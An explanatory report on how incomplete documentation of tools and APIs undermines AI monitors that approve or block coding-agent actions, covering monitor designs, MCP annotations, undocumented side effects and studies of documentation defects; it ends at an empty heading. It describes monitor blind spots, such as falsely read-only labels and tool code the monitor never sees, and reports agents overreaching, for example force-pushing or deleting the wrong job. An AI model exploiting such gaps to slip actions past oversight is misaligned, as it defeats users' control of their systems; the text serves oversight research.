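# How incomplete documentation undermines a model's judgment of what an agent's action will do

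## How a monitor judges an action before it runs

An AI agent is a model that acts by running commands or calling tools. The most familiar kind are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read and edit a programmer's files, run programs and push the results to shared repositories. A tool call is a request that an agent makes to a program or service, including arguments such as which file to delete or which city to look up. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so the software around the agent often holds a call until something has checked it. A person used to do this by clicking "approve", but increasingly the check is done by a monitor, a second model that reads the proposed call and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

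People turned out to be poor at judging actions before they run. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on code and showed each of them one prompt that displayed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the monitor blocked 937 of them. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the monitor on. Such monitors are still uncommon elsewhere. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default path of a tool call through 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found no approval step in 32 of them. Seven ask the user, one (Codex) decides from labels on the tool, and one (Qwen Code) leaves the decision to a model.

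The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous from their text, and a monitor needs little more than steady attention to catch commands like these. Calls whose text looks harmless are harder to judge, because the monitor has to know what the program being called will do.

### From proposal to decision

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as a weather lookup. Its code looks up the weather, but it also saves the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have no bad intent and might want the data for later recommendations. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to this tool for the weather in New York.

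Before the agent can propose an action, the application around it requests a list of tools from their server. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. The agent reads these, picks the tool whose description fits the request and writes the call. The call is short. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard for such tools, gives an example with the name `get_weather` and one argument, "New York".

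The system then sorts the agent's calls, and many never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code first allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. It then allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the monitor. Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on files and network, and consults a monitor only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI: 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, 720 went to review, and the monitor denied seven.

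For outside tools, this sorting already depends on documentation. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, one trigger for review is a tool call that needs approval because of the labels its server attaches. If the weather tool's author has labelled it read-only, the call may never reach Codex's monitor.

The monitors in the two products see different information. Anthropic's reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor, and the output of earlier tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. For a call to the weather tool, that would leave little more than a name and a city. More recently, Anthropic has added some facts about the system, such as whether a code push would go to a public repository. OpenAI's monitor sees more of the session: user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant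 tool calls and their outputs. Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor*, a March 2026 change to the Codex source code, puts a call to an outside tool into a review request that has fields for the server, the tool's name, arguments, title and description, and three yes-or-no labels, but no field for the tool's code.

The monitor uses this material to work out what the call will do. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its real-world impact rather than by the surface text of the command. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script. If the agent chains several commands, the monitor treats the whole chain as one action. It can evaluate the script because the agent wrote it during the session, so the text is in the transcript. Nobody in the session wrote the weather tool, so the monitor has only the tool's description, or just its name, and has to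 fill in the rest from what it learned about weather tools in training. The natural conclusion is that the call is a harmless lookup.

The monitor then weighs the action's effects. Claude Code ships with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. The monitor checks the action against those rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. A first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only flagged actions get a second pass, which includes written-out reasoning. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the full procedure blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

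If the monitor approves a call, it runs. Otherwise, the agent receives a reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. The monitor would very likely approve the weather lookup, and running it would change the user's profile.

### What stands in for the code

Documentation is any text about what an operation does. A shell command such as `rm` or `git push` comes with a manual page. An API, the set of operations that a program or service offers to other programs, normally has a reference that lists each operation, its parameters and its errors. Programmers leave comments in their code. A tool for AI agents has a tool description, which consists of the name, argument list and text that a model is given.

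A tool description can arrive with the request. Manual pages and API references usually do not, so the monitor relies on what it learned about them in training, which may mix several versions with forum answers and other people's scripts. It sees code comments only if the agent has opened the file, and Anthropic's monitor would not see them even then because it does not receive tool outputs.

The monitor can't easily read a tool's code because the tool server is a separate program, often on someone else's machine, and the protocol carries only definitions and results. Shi and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" in which the model sees the tool's description but not its implementation, and the protocol has no built-in way to check one against the other. Even when the server is on the user's own disk, reading its code takes time, and a first pass that answers with one token leaves no time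 for that. Codex's monitor is itself an agent and can make read-only checks to gather missing context, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

### MCP and its four annotations

The weather tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers offer tools to AI applications. The host is the application the user works in, which runs the model and forwards its calls. Besides a name, a schema and a description, a tool definition may carry annotations, optional labels about the tool's behaviour. *Class ToolAnnotations*, an MCP reference page for programmers, defines four that are yes-or-no hints. The project that maintains the standard has suggested how an application might act on each hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

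| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | What an application might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads and changes no data in any system | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, beyond merely adding things | True | Warn the user before the call runs |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
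| `openWorldHint` | The tool can deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The third column amounts to assuming the worse when a label is missing, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The Model Context Protocol specification also requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because whoever writes a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files.

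During the original review of MCP's annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use an untrusted annotation. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and let each application choose how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol reports that many servers now ship without annotations and that applications vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

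Codex shows how much approval rules can vary. OpenAI has it ask for approval whenever a tool is annotated as destructive. But in the March 2026 source code, a tool with no annotations needed no approval in automatic mode, which is the reverse of MCP's default. By November, Yao and colleagues found that Codex asks unless the annotations explicitly mark the tool as safe. In 39 of the 41 hosts they studied, a destructive annotation made no difference, because the host either asked anyway or ignored the annotation.

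Even an accurate label is coarse. A tool with `destructiveHint` set to true could delete anything from a draft to a database. A label also describes only one tool, but the danger may come from a combination of tools, such as when a session can both search a mailbox and send messages to strangers.

A developer who thinks of the weather tool as a lookup could easily mark it read-only in good faith, although it does not meet the official definition because it updates a profile. The tool's description also doesn't mention the usage history, and nothing in MCP makes a monitor treat that omission as a reason for caution. The protocol specifies what an application should assume when `destructiveHint` is absent, but not when the description leaves something out.

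### Authority, malice and impact

A monitor can judge an action on any of three questions: whether the user authorised it, whether someone hostile is behind it, and what it will change. Deployed monitors mix these questions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's documentation, according to which the monitor blocks actions that go beyond the task, target infrastructure it does not recognise as trusted, or appear to be driven by hostile content. These rules mostly concern authority and malice. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a monitor that treats risk and permission separately. It may approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised.

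The answers can differ. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-looking name. Nobody was hostile and the effect was clear, but the agent lacked authority over that job. In another of the company's examples, the problem is malice, because a file contains an instruction to post the user's secret keys to a web address. Anthropic also describes honest mistakes of the same kind as the weather call, such as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In these cases the agent is wrong about what a command will do, even if the user asked for exactly that command and no attacker is involved.

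The argument about documentation concerns only an action's impact, which is the change it makes to the world, weighted by how much that change matters. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a company's accounts are the same operation, but the second has a far greater impact.

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its monitor let through and found that in most of them the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, it identified the danger of a force-push (a command that overwrites shared history) but wrongly treated "clean up the PR" as consent to it. This is evidence that incomplete documentation does not explain every failure. However, the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample could not include side effects that nobody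 noticed. Judging consent also requires some idea of an action's impact, since a monitor cannot tell whether a user agreed to an effect it has not identified.

### The argument in four premises

The case that incomplete documentation undermines a monitor's judgment of impact rests on four claims.

1. The monitor's estimate of what a call will change rests on documentation, either text that comes with the call or the monitor's memory of such text.
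2. That documentation omits or misstates effects that matter.
3. The monitor reads an omission as the absence of an effect.
4. Nothing else that the monitor sees corrects the error.

When all four hold, the monitor underestimates the impact of calls with undocumented effects and allows some it should have stopped. They can hold more strongly for some tools than for others. The argument is weak for an `rm` command, because its text names the files it will delete and any current model was trained on a great deal of text about `rm`. It is much stronger for an unfamiliar tool with a one-line description.

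A monitor could estimate an action's impact by multiplying the probability of each possible effect by how much it would matter, then adding up the products. Where the documentation leaves out an effect, the monitor has to supply the probability itself. If it used the rate at which tools with similar descriptions have that effect, its estimates would be off for single calls but about right on average. If it instead assumed a probability near zero, every omission would lower the estimate.

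All four premises are empirical, and researchers can test them separately. To find out whether the estimate rests on documentation, they can rewrite a tool's description, leave its code alone and see whether the verdict changes. Once they agree on which effects matter, they can measure how often documentation omits them by comparing text with code over a large sample. To test how a monitor interprets omissions, they can show it the same call under three descriptions: one that mentions the effect, one that omits it and one that rules it out. If the verdicts are the same for the last two, the monitor is treating an unmentioned effect as one that won't occur. For the last premise, they can add other evidence and see whether the estimate improves. Anthropic now shows its monitor the state of the repository before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work, so the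 monitor can identify what would be lost. The same information would not help with the weather tool, because its extra effects are in code that the monitor never reads.

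## What counts as an undocumented side effect

A side effect is a change that an operation makes beyond the result the caller wanted. When the weather tool looks up New York, the forecast is the result and the updated user profile is a side effect. A side effect is undocumented if the documentation available to the caller does not mention it, so the same side effect can be documented for one caller and undocumented for another. For a monitor that receives only a name and a description from the server, the profile update is undocumented even if the developer describes it on the project's website.

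### How documentation fails a reader

The weather tool's description is accurate but incomplete, and nothing in it indicates that anything is missing.

A false statement can do more damage than an omission. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool described as prompting the user for explicit approval before sending any order to the exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately. They also found a PDF converter that was described as local but uploaded the file to an outside service. A monitor that reads such a description closely has more reason to trust the wrong answer than one that skims it.

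Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong about a tool's effects. "Process local files" could describe a tool that searches, compresses or deletes files. A careful reader can at least see that the description is vague and ask for more detail.

Drift occurs when software or its documentation changes so that the two no longer match. It is more a cause of bad documentation than a separate kind, because the resulting documentation still either omits something or says something false. But drift matters for prevention. If a developer adds analytics to the second version of the weather tool without updating the description, a reviewer who checked the first version will have found nothing wrong.

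Finally, a side effect can be documented accurately and completely, but on a page that the reader did not open. The reference entry for "delete user" might cover only the account, while a page on data retention explains that the user's files are deleted too. Of all these failures, a monitor could most easily fix this one by reading more.

### A formal definition

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, its description D and its code C. They write Φ for functionality, the job the tool does, and Ψ for the set of effects it has on its environment. Each comes in a claimed version, taken from D, and an actual version, taken from C. A tool has a description-code inconsistency when

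`Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual   or   Ψ_actual ⊈ Ψ_claimed`

A tool has an undocumented side effect if it does a different job from the one in its description, or if it has an effect that the description does not disclose.

A description must match the tool's functionality exactly, but the effects it claims only have to include the actual ones. A description that lists a deletion that never happens therefore passes the test on effects. So does "may change any data on this machine", as long as the tool's effects stay on the machine. That description would be nearly useless to a monitor, so a description can pass the test without being informative.

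The paper illustrates its seven types of inconsistency with variants of a file-search tool.

| Description | What the code does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Search local files by name | Opens the searched folder to every account on the machine, then searches | Undeclared effect: state mutation |
| Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server | Undeclared effect: data leakage |
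| Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches | Undeclared effect: resource overconsumption |
| Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage | Undeclared functionality |
| Search local files by name | Deletes the file with that name | Misclaimed functionality |
| Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | Overclaimed functionality |
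| Process local files | Searches local files by name | Ambiguous functionality |

In the variant that changes permissions, the search returns the right files and the user sees nothing odd. But the code also sets the folder's permissions to 777, which lets any account on the machine add or delete files there, and the setting remains after the search ends. This hardly matters on a laptop with one user, but on a shared server it could expose a whole team's work.

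The variant that uploads the query does not change the user's disk, so comparing the machine before and after would show no difference. But another party now has the query, and even a file name can be sensitive, for example if it contains a patient's name or the name of a company that someone plans to buy.

The disk index needs an extra condition because every program uses some processor time and memory, and a definition that counted all of it would apply to every tool. Shi and colleagues therefore count undeclared resource use only above a threshold, τ. They set no threshold for changes of state, so formally one altered byte counts.

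The types overlap more than the table suggests. The tool that also searches cloud storage has to send the file name off the machine, much as the uploading tool does, but it counts as undeclared functionality because the user gets extra results back. One real tool in the study was described as returning a document's text but also wrote intermediate files to disk. The researchers classified this as resource overconsumption, though the files are also a lasting change of state. Both descriptions are inconsistent with what the tools do however the side effects are classified, and for a monitor, detecting the inconsistency matters more than classifying it.

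### Why silence is hard to read

A developer can't document everything a tool leaves alone, because the list would be endless. For example, the weather tool does not delete files, send email or change passwords. Early AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs reason about actions in formal logic, and it became known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines it as the challenge of representing an action's effects without also having to represent a large number of obvious non-effects.

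In a classic example, someone looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. To prove that a conversation follows, a program must be given the facts that the caller still has a telephone after opening the book and that the other person is still at home. Nobody would bother to tell a human this, but a strict logic can't derive anything its premises leave open. With n actions and m facts about the world, the program may need as many as n × m statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact. For a server with 30 tools and 200 kinds of record, that could come to 6,000 statements.

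People write documentation by listing only what an action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same, which avoids having to list everything the action leaves unchanged. This presumption treats a missing statement as false, and *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) examines when a reader is justified in doing that. In Reiter's example, an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so the natural conclusion is that it does not. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

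The two assumptions can give different answers to the same question. Another of Reiter's databases covers four teachers and lists two of them as teaching student B. If someone asks which teachers do not teach B, the closed-world answer is the other two. The open-world answer is nobody, because the database has no entry stating that a teacher does not teach B.

Reiter said that anyone who uses the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. He thought that most applications met this condition. An airline has good reason to meet it, since it can hardly sell seats on a flight missing from its own database. A tool's author has no comparable reason to record every effect, because the tool works just as well if the description leaves some out.

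Closed-world reasoning is even less reliable when the text is vague. Reiter showed that it can produce a contradiction when a database contains an either-or statement. Suppose a tool's description reads "saves results to disk or to cloud storage". The text does not establish that the tool writes to disk, so a strict closed-world reader concludes that it doesn't. The same reasoning rules out cloud storage. Together, these conclusions contradict the description, which the reader accepted as true.

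In 1980, Reiter proposed a default rule for actions, under which facts persist unless something is known to change them. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the rule remained suspect for years, until advances in logic programming and in solvers for logical problems vindicated it and made it a basis for important applications. Presuming that things stay the same is therefore a respectable way to reason, but it depends on a complete account of what does change, which the weather tool's description lacks.

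A monitor cannot rely on just one of the two assumptions. Under the closed-world assumption, it would pass the weather tool as a pure lookup. Under the open-world assumption, it could not rule out that the tool wipes the disk, and it would have to stop nearly every call to an outside tool for similar reasons. In practice, it has to treat some omissions as evidence that an effect doesn't occur and others as missing information, and the description doesn't show which are which.

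### Clauses that close the list

Software engineers ran into the frame problem when they wrote formal specifications of procedures. The standard style gives a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which will hold afterwards. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, describe cases where such specifications become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They attribute this to having no way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)".

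The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for writing specifications into Java programs, has a clause that does this job. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks programs against these specifications, introduces the clause with a program that has two counters. The procedure `increment1` adds one to the first counter, and its postcondition states that. A test sets both counters to zero, calls `increment1`, and asserts that the first counter is now one and the second is still zero. OpenJML proves the first assertion but cannot prove the second.

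The code for `increment1` never touches the second counter, but the tool analyzes a call using only the called procedure's specification, much like a monitor working from a tool description. The postcondition gives the first counter's new value and does not mention the second.

The developer could add a postcondition that the second counter stays the same. That works for two counters but not for a real program, where the caller may have thousands of variables, some of which the procedure's author cannot see. JML instead uses one extra line, `assignable counter1;`, which allows the procedure to assign to the first counter and to no other existing variable that the caller could observe. With that line, the tool proves both claims.

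The clause lets the caller assume that anything missing from its list stays unchanged. The caller can rely on this because the checker rejects any procedure that assigns to something outside the list, even if the procedure writes back the value that was already there.

Formal specification languages also need a rule for specifications that have no such clause, and their rules differ. In current JML, a missing clause means `assignable \everything`, so the call may have changed anything in memory. According to OpenJML, this makes it very difficult to prove anything about a program that makes the call. *The Modifies Clause*, from the Larch/C++ manual, gives the opposite rule, under which a missing clause means that the procedure modifies nothing. Early versions of JML also followed this rule, so a specification that once meant a procedure changed nothing could later mean that it might change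 anything. *Method Specifications*, a chapter of the 2013 JML manual, gives a third rule for JML's short form of specification, in which a missing clause counts as "not specified" and tools may interpret it differently.

So even in a formal language, the meaning of an omission depends on a convention. English prose has no such convention. The description "Search local files by name" could cover everything the tool does or only the part its author thought worth mentioning. An author can add "and changes nothing else", but no checker compares that claim with the code.

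MCP's annotations come closest to an `assignable` clause. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true corresponds roughly to `assignable \nothing`, and the cautious defaults for missing labels resemble `assignable \everything`. No annotation can express the useful middle ground, such as that a tool writes only to the usage history.

### Hard cases

A tool that writes a line to a log each time it runs makes a lasting change of state, which is an undeclared side effect under the definition by Shi and colleagues unless the description mentions it. JML is more lenient in one respect. According to *Method Specifications*, the `assignable` clause does not restrict storage that a procedure creates while it runs. By analogy, a tool that starts a new log file would be exempt and one that adds a line to an existing file would not. Users are likely to care little about that distinction and more about what the log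 contains. A line with the time of the call is trivial, but the weather tool's usage history is also a log, and over a year it would record every city the user asked about.

A cache keeps copies of earlier results so that later requests are faster. Whether using one counts as a side effect depends on whose point of view is used. Larch/C++'s restrictions on changes apply to an object's abstract value, which is roughly the value a caller sees, regardless of how the program stores it. By that standard, a cache that only speeds up the next answer changes nothing, but one that returns yesterday's exchange rate today does have an effect, because the caller can see the difference.

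Billing changes a record at the provider but nothing on the user's machine, so it could be classed as a change of state or as a cost subject to a threshold. JML specifies resource use separately from changes of state, with clauses for the maximum time and memory of a call. OpenJML's *JML Reference Manual* treats a missing time clause as allowing infinite time, so leaving resource use out of a specification places no limit on it. A charge of a tenth of a cent is negligible for one call, but a loop of a million calls costs $1,000, which a per-call threshold would miss. The price may well be public, on a pricing page that the monitor never opens.

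A deletion that also removes the backups is the most serious case here, even though the description mentioned deletion, because the extra effect takes away the means of undoing the declared one. Larch/C++ sensibly separates permission to modify an object from permission to destroy it. Destruction needs its own clause, called `trashes`, and every existing object not listed there must survive. A specification that listed only the database would therefore guarantee that separate backups remained. The ordinary English description "deletes the database" gives no such guarantee, so a monitor that assumed the backups would survive could approve a call that nobody can reverse.

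The last case is an email that follows from a database write. Suppose a tool's description reads "updates the status of an order", and its code changes one field in one row. That change activates a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after certain changes), which notifies another service that emails the customer. The tool's own code doesn't send the email, so whether the email counts as one of the tool's actual effects depends on whether Ψ covers everything that follows from the call or only what that code does. A monitor concerned with impact needs the wider reading, because the customer receives the email either way.

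JML deals with part of this problem by requiring a procedure's `assignable` clause to cover everything that the procedures it calls may assign to. A developer who lets a called procedure change more things must also widen the caller's clause, or the check fails. Ordinary documentation has no such check, so a colleague can add the email trigger next month and make the tool's description incomplete without changing the tool.

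### When an omission misleads

No description can mention everything, and trying would make it worse. One of Shi and colleagues' recommendations to developers is to disclose auxiliary functions, outside data flows, changes of state and unusually high costs. Because only the costs have to be unusual, the advice taken literally covers every log line and temporary file. A monitor would then have to find an upload to a remote server among a dozen entries that make no difference.

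OpenJML accepts deliberate "under-specification", with the right degree of precision depending on the specification's context and purpose. A monitor uses documentation to decide whether a call should run, so omitting an effect is misleading if knowing about it could change that decision. Open permissions on a shared folder or the loss of the backups would change it, but a temporary file that the tool removes afterwards almost never would. The weather tool's profile update is a less clear case. Most users would allow the lookup anyway, but someone checking the weather in a city they are visiting secretly might not.

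By this test, the same sentence can be adequate for one reader and misleading for another. A programmer choosing between two weather tools mainly wants to know which returns the right forecast, and a one-line description may be enough. Authors usually write for such readers. The monitor uses the same text to judge what an action will do, so an omission can mislead it even when the author wasn't careless.

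A partial list of effects may be riskier than none, because it gives readers more reason to think the list is complete. Shi and colleagues found a tool with the description "Save the generated server code to a file." Its code also changed the file's permissions to make it executable. Because the description mentions one change to the disk, a reader could easily assume the tool makes no others there.

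## How often software documentation is wrong or silent

The argument's second premise is that documentation omits or misstates effects that matter. Research on tool descriptions for AI agents is recent, but software engineers have studied documentation written for people for more than twenty years. Their work is relevant to monitors because much of what a model has learned about a command or an API comes from such text. Many of the studies examined what documentation contains or what its readers complained about. A smaller group compared the text with what the code does, which tests the premise more directly.

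### What reference pages contain

Maalej and Robillard (2013), in *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, took a random sample of 5,574 entries from the references for Java and for Microsoft's .NET platform. An entry is the text attached to one element of the API, such as a method (a named operation that a program can call). Seventeen trained coders read the sample, about 431,000 words in all. Two of them rated each entry independently and marked each of twelve kinds of knowledge as present or absent. These are some of the results for methods:

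| Kind of knowledge | Java method entries | .NET method entries |
|---|---|---|
| What the operation does, or what happens when a program uses it | 70.6% | 68.5% |
| Rules for the caller | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Purpose of the operation, or the reason for its design | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Performance, other qualities and internal workings | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Uninformative boilerplate | 45.5% | 53.5% |

In about three method entries out of ten, the coders found nothing about what the method does. Programmers can probably understand some of these methods well enough from their names. But the entries are unlikely to document any side effects, because the coders would normally have counted a sentence about a side effect as a description of what the method does.

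The other seven in ten describe some behaviour, but the description could be thorough or as thin as the weather tool's. The coders recorded only whether each of twelve kinds of knowledge was present, and side effects were not one of them. The entries were also short, with a median of 32 words for a Java method or field.

Rules for the caller, which researchers call directives, appeared in about one method entry in ten. Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues (2011), in *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?*, read more than 6,000 pieces of Java documentation and sorted the directives into 23 kinds. Their full collection of 20,574 entries, from the Java Development Kit, a user-interface toolkit and a data-structure library, was too large to read, so they searched for words that tend to signal a rule, such as "must", "only" and "before", and classified a sample of the matches. One directive requires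 the caller to supply a value for a timestamp, and breaking it would probably cause an error that shows up in early testing. Another warns that a data structure is not safe for several threads to use at once. Ignoring that warning causes erratic faults that are hard to trace.

This method finds only written rules, so the 23 kinds cover what documentation writers warn about, not what they leave out. A directive may also omit what happens if it is broken. "Call this only once per order" would suggest to a careful reader that a second call does something unwanted, such as charging the customer again, but the reader has to guess what.

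### What readers complain about

Uddin and Robillard (2015), in *How API Documentation Fails*, surveyed a total of 323 professional developers in two rounds and examined 179 units of API documentation. Of ten common problems, the three most severe were ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrect content. Respondents often described six of the ten as "blockers" that had forced them to use another API. A monitor can't switch to another API, because it has to judge the call it is given.

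In *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (2019), Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues examined complaints and corrections recorded as they happened, whereas surveys depend on what developers remember. They collected about 806,000 candidate items from GitHub, Apache mailing lists and the programming forum Stack Overflow, then read a sample of 878. Of these, 485 concerned the documentation's content, which was incomplete in 268 cases, outdated in 190 and incorrect in 72. Some items fell into more than one group.

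Incomplete content came up almost four times as often as incorrect content. This may partly reflect which problems are easy to notice. Developers notice when they can't find an instruction, but they have no reason to look for a side effect they have never heard of. The sample also can't be used to estimate what share of documentation is defective, because the researchers selected items that were already about documentation.

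In one of the 72 cases of incorrect documentation, the documentation for acid-state, a data storage library for the programming language Haskell, said that users could safely remove a folder called Archive. A user reported that removing it could easily cause permanent data loss. A monitor that remembered the documentation could have judged an agent's deletion of that folder harmless.

### Misleading names

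A monitor sometimes has little information beyond a name, and names can be wrong too. Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues ran an automatic detector over 1,642 releases of 75 popular Java libraries for *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs* (2018). The detector looks for methods whose name, comments and code do not fit together. It flagged 33,633 of about 1.6 million public methods, or 2.1%, and 64% of the releases contained at least one flagged method.

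One of its twelve patterns comes close to an undocumented side effect. Programmers expect a method whose name begins with "get" to return a stored value, and the detector flags those that also do something undocumented. It found 2,680 of them, fewer than 0.2% of the public methods. Most of the other patterns concern what a method returns. For example, programmers expect `isReady` to return true or false, and the detector flags it if it returns something else.

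The 0.2% probably underestimates the share of methods that do more than their names suggest. It covers only "get" methods, and the detector examines each method's code without following calls to other methods. In one library, the comment on the `concat` method mentions an error for missing input. The detector flagged the method because it found no check for missing input, but the check was in a second method that `concat` calls. The detector could miss an extra effect in a second method for the same reason.

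The researchers also tested whether the flagged methods lead to bugs. When a project used one for the first time, the odds that the change introduced a bug were 29% higher than for other methods. But when they read these changes, they found no strong evidence that the misleading names had caused the bugs. In the `concat` case, for instance, the change contained an unrelated bug.

Only 46.2% of the public methods had a description in Javadoc, Java's standard format for documentation comments, and excluding simple methods that read or set a value barely changed that figure. Among the methods that other projects called, however, 83.9% had a description. Developers may prefer documented methods, or authors may document the methods they expect people to use. In either case, an agent that calls a rarely used part of a library is more likely to reach undocumented code.

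### Errors and exceptions missing from the documentation

Studies that compare documentation with code mostly concern failures. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Rubio González and Liblit (2010) examined 42 file-related Linux system calls, which are requests that a program makes to the operating system. When a system call fails, it returns an error code, and the manual page lists the codes that a programmer should expect. The researchers used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find the codes that each call could return on 52 file systems. They found more than 1,700 instances of undocumented error codes, and every file system and system call in the study had some.

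An undocumented error code can lead to damage, even though the code itself is not a side effect. Suppose an agent writes a script that copies files to a backup disk and then deletes the originals. If the script stops only for errors listed in the manual page, it could continue after an undocumented error and delete files it had failed to copy. A monitor that judged the script against the same manual page would not detect the problem.

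In Java, a method reports a failure by throwing an exception, which crashes the program if no code handles it. In *Undocumented and Unchecked*, Kechagia and Spinellis (2014) took about 4,900 crash reports from 1,800 Android apps. For each one, they found the last call from the app into a library and checked whether Android's reference documented the exception. Of 186 Android methods involved in crashes, 128 (69%) had undocumented exceptions. Those methods accounted for 944 crash reports, or 19% of the total.

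The researchers suggested that better documentation might have prevented these crashes, but called the 19% an upper bound. Some of the exceptions occur when a device runs out of memory, which an API's author cannot always anticipate. They also found that only 18% of Android's distinct non-private methods had any documented exceptions. Their conclusion mistakenly gives 18% as the undocumented share, but the paper's results and a later post, XRDS's *Unchecked Exceptions*, both give it as the documented share.

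Kechagia, Fragkoulis and colleagues (2018) tested the suggestion about prevention in a larger study, *The Exception Handling Riddle*. They analysed ten versions of Android's API, 3,539 apps and data from 901,274 crashes. Almost 10% of the undocumented exceptions they found in Android's code also appeared in the crash data. The rest may be rare or never occur in practice, or apps may handle them. The researchers also ran a randomised controlled trial, in which adding the missing exceptions to the documentation was ineffective. Making them "checked", so that Java's compiler rejects a program that ignores them, worked better.

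The trial is evidence against the idea that better documentation would have prevented most of those crashes. It is weaker evidence about monitors, because a programmer may never open the relevant page, while an application can give it to a monitor with every call. Programmers also can't look up a risk they don't suspect. In *Exception handling bug hazards in Android*, a survey of 71 developers indicated that they were unaware of frequent, undocumented exception behaviour.

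### Rules that the code enforces and the documentation omits

Java programmers can add a tab to a window with the method `addTab`, whose documentation indicates that the tab can hold any user interface component. But if the component is itself a window, the program throws an exception. `addTab` calls `insertTab`, which calls `addImpl`, where the check takes place. Of the three methods, only `addImpl` has documentation that mentions the restriction.

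This example comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Automatic Detection and Repair Recommendation of Directive Defects in Java API Documentation*. They built a tool that extracts rules about a method's arguments from its documentation and from its code, following calls to a depth of four. The tool turns both sets of rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to find disagreements. The rules cover whether an argument may be null (missing), what range it must fall in and what type it must have. Three master's students then checked every result and settled disputes by majority vote.

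The tool found 2,510 rules in the code of Java's graphics and interface packages. The students' judgments imply that the documentation omitted or misstated 1,541 of them (61%). The share was 36% of 2,933 rules in twelve other groups of Java packages and 63% of 830 rules in parts of Android. These figures include defects that the students caught and the tool missed, and they exclude the tool's false alarms. The paper's headline counts of detected defects include the false alarms, which made up 41% of the detections in the twelve other groups.

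In the graphics and interface packages, the documentation was defective for 37% of the rules that forbid a null argument but for 87% of the rules that allow one. Documentation writers were much better at recording what would break a program than what would work. If they treat side effects the same way, they will be more likely to document an effect that makes a call fail than one that lets it run normally. The weather tool's profile update is the second kind, because the forecast arrives whether or not the update happens.

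Zhou and colleagues assumed that the code was correct because it had been extensively tested, so they counted every disagreement between code and documentation as a defect in the documentation. That assumption is reasonable for a mature library but not in general. Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *AURC*, searched ten popular codebases and found 529 new bugs in the code as well as 224 new defects in the documentation. A monitor, though, needs to know what the code will do, even when the error is in the code.

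Other errors are simpler, such as a method name that does not match the code or a code sample that no longer works. *Detecting API documentation errors* (Zhong and Su, 2013) presents a tool that found more than 1,000 new errors of this kind in the documentation of five widely used libraries, whose developers confirmed and fixed many of them. Such errors are inconvenient but often easy to notice, because a program that uses a wrong name usually fails at once. An agent may then read the error message and try something else.

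### Permission checks in Android

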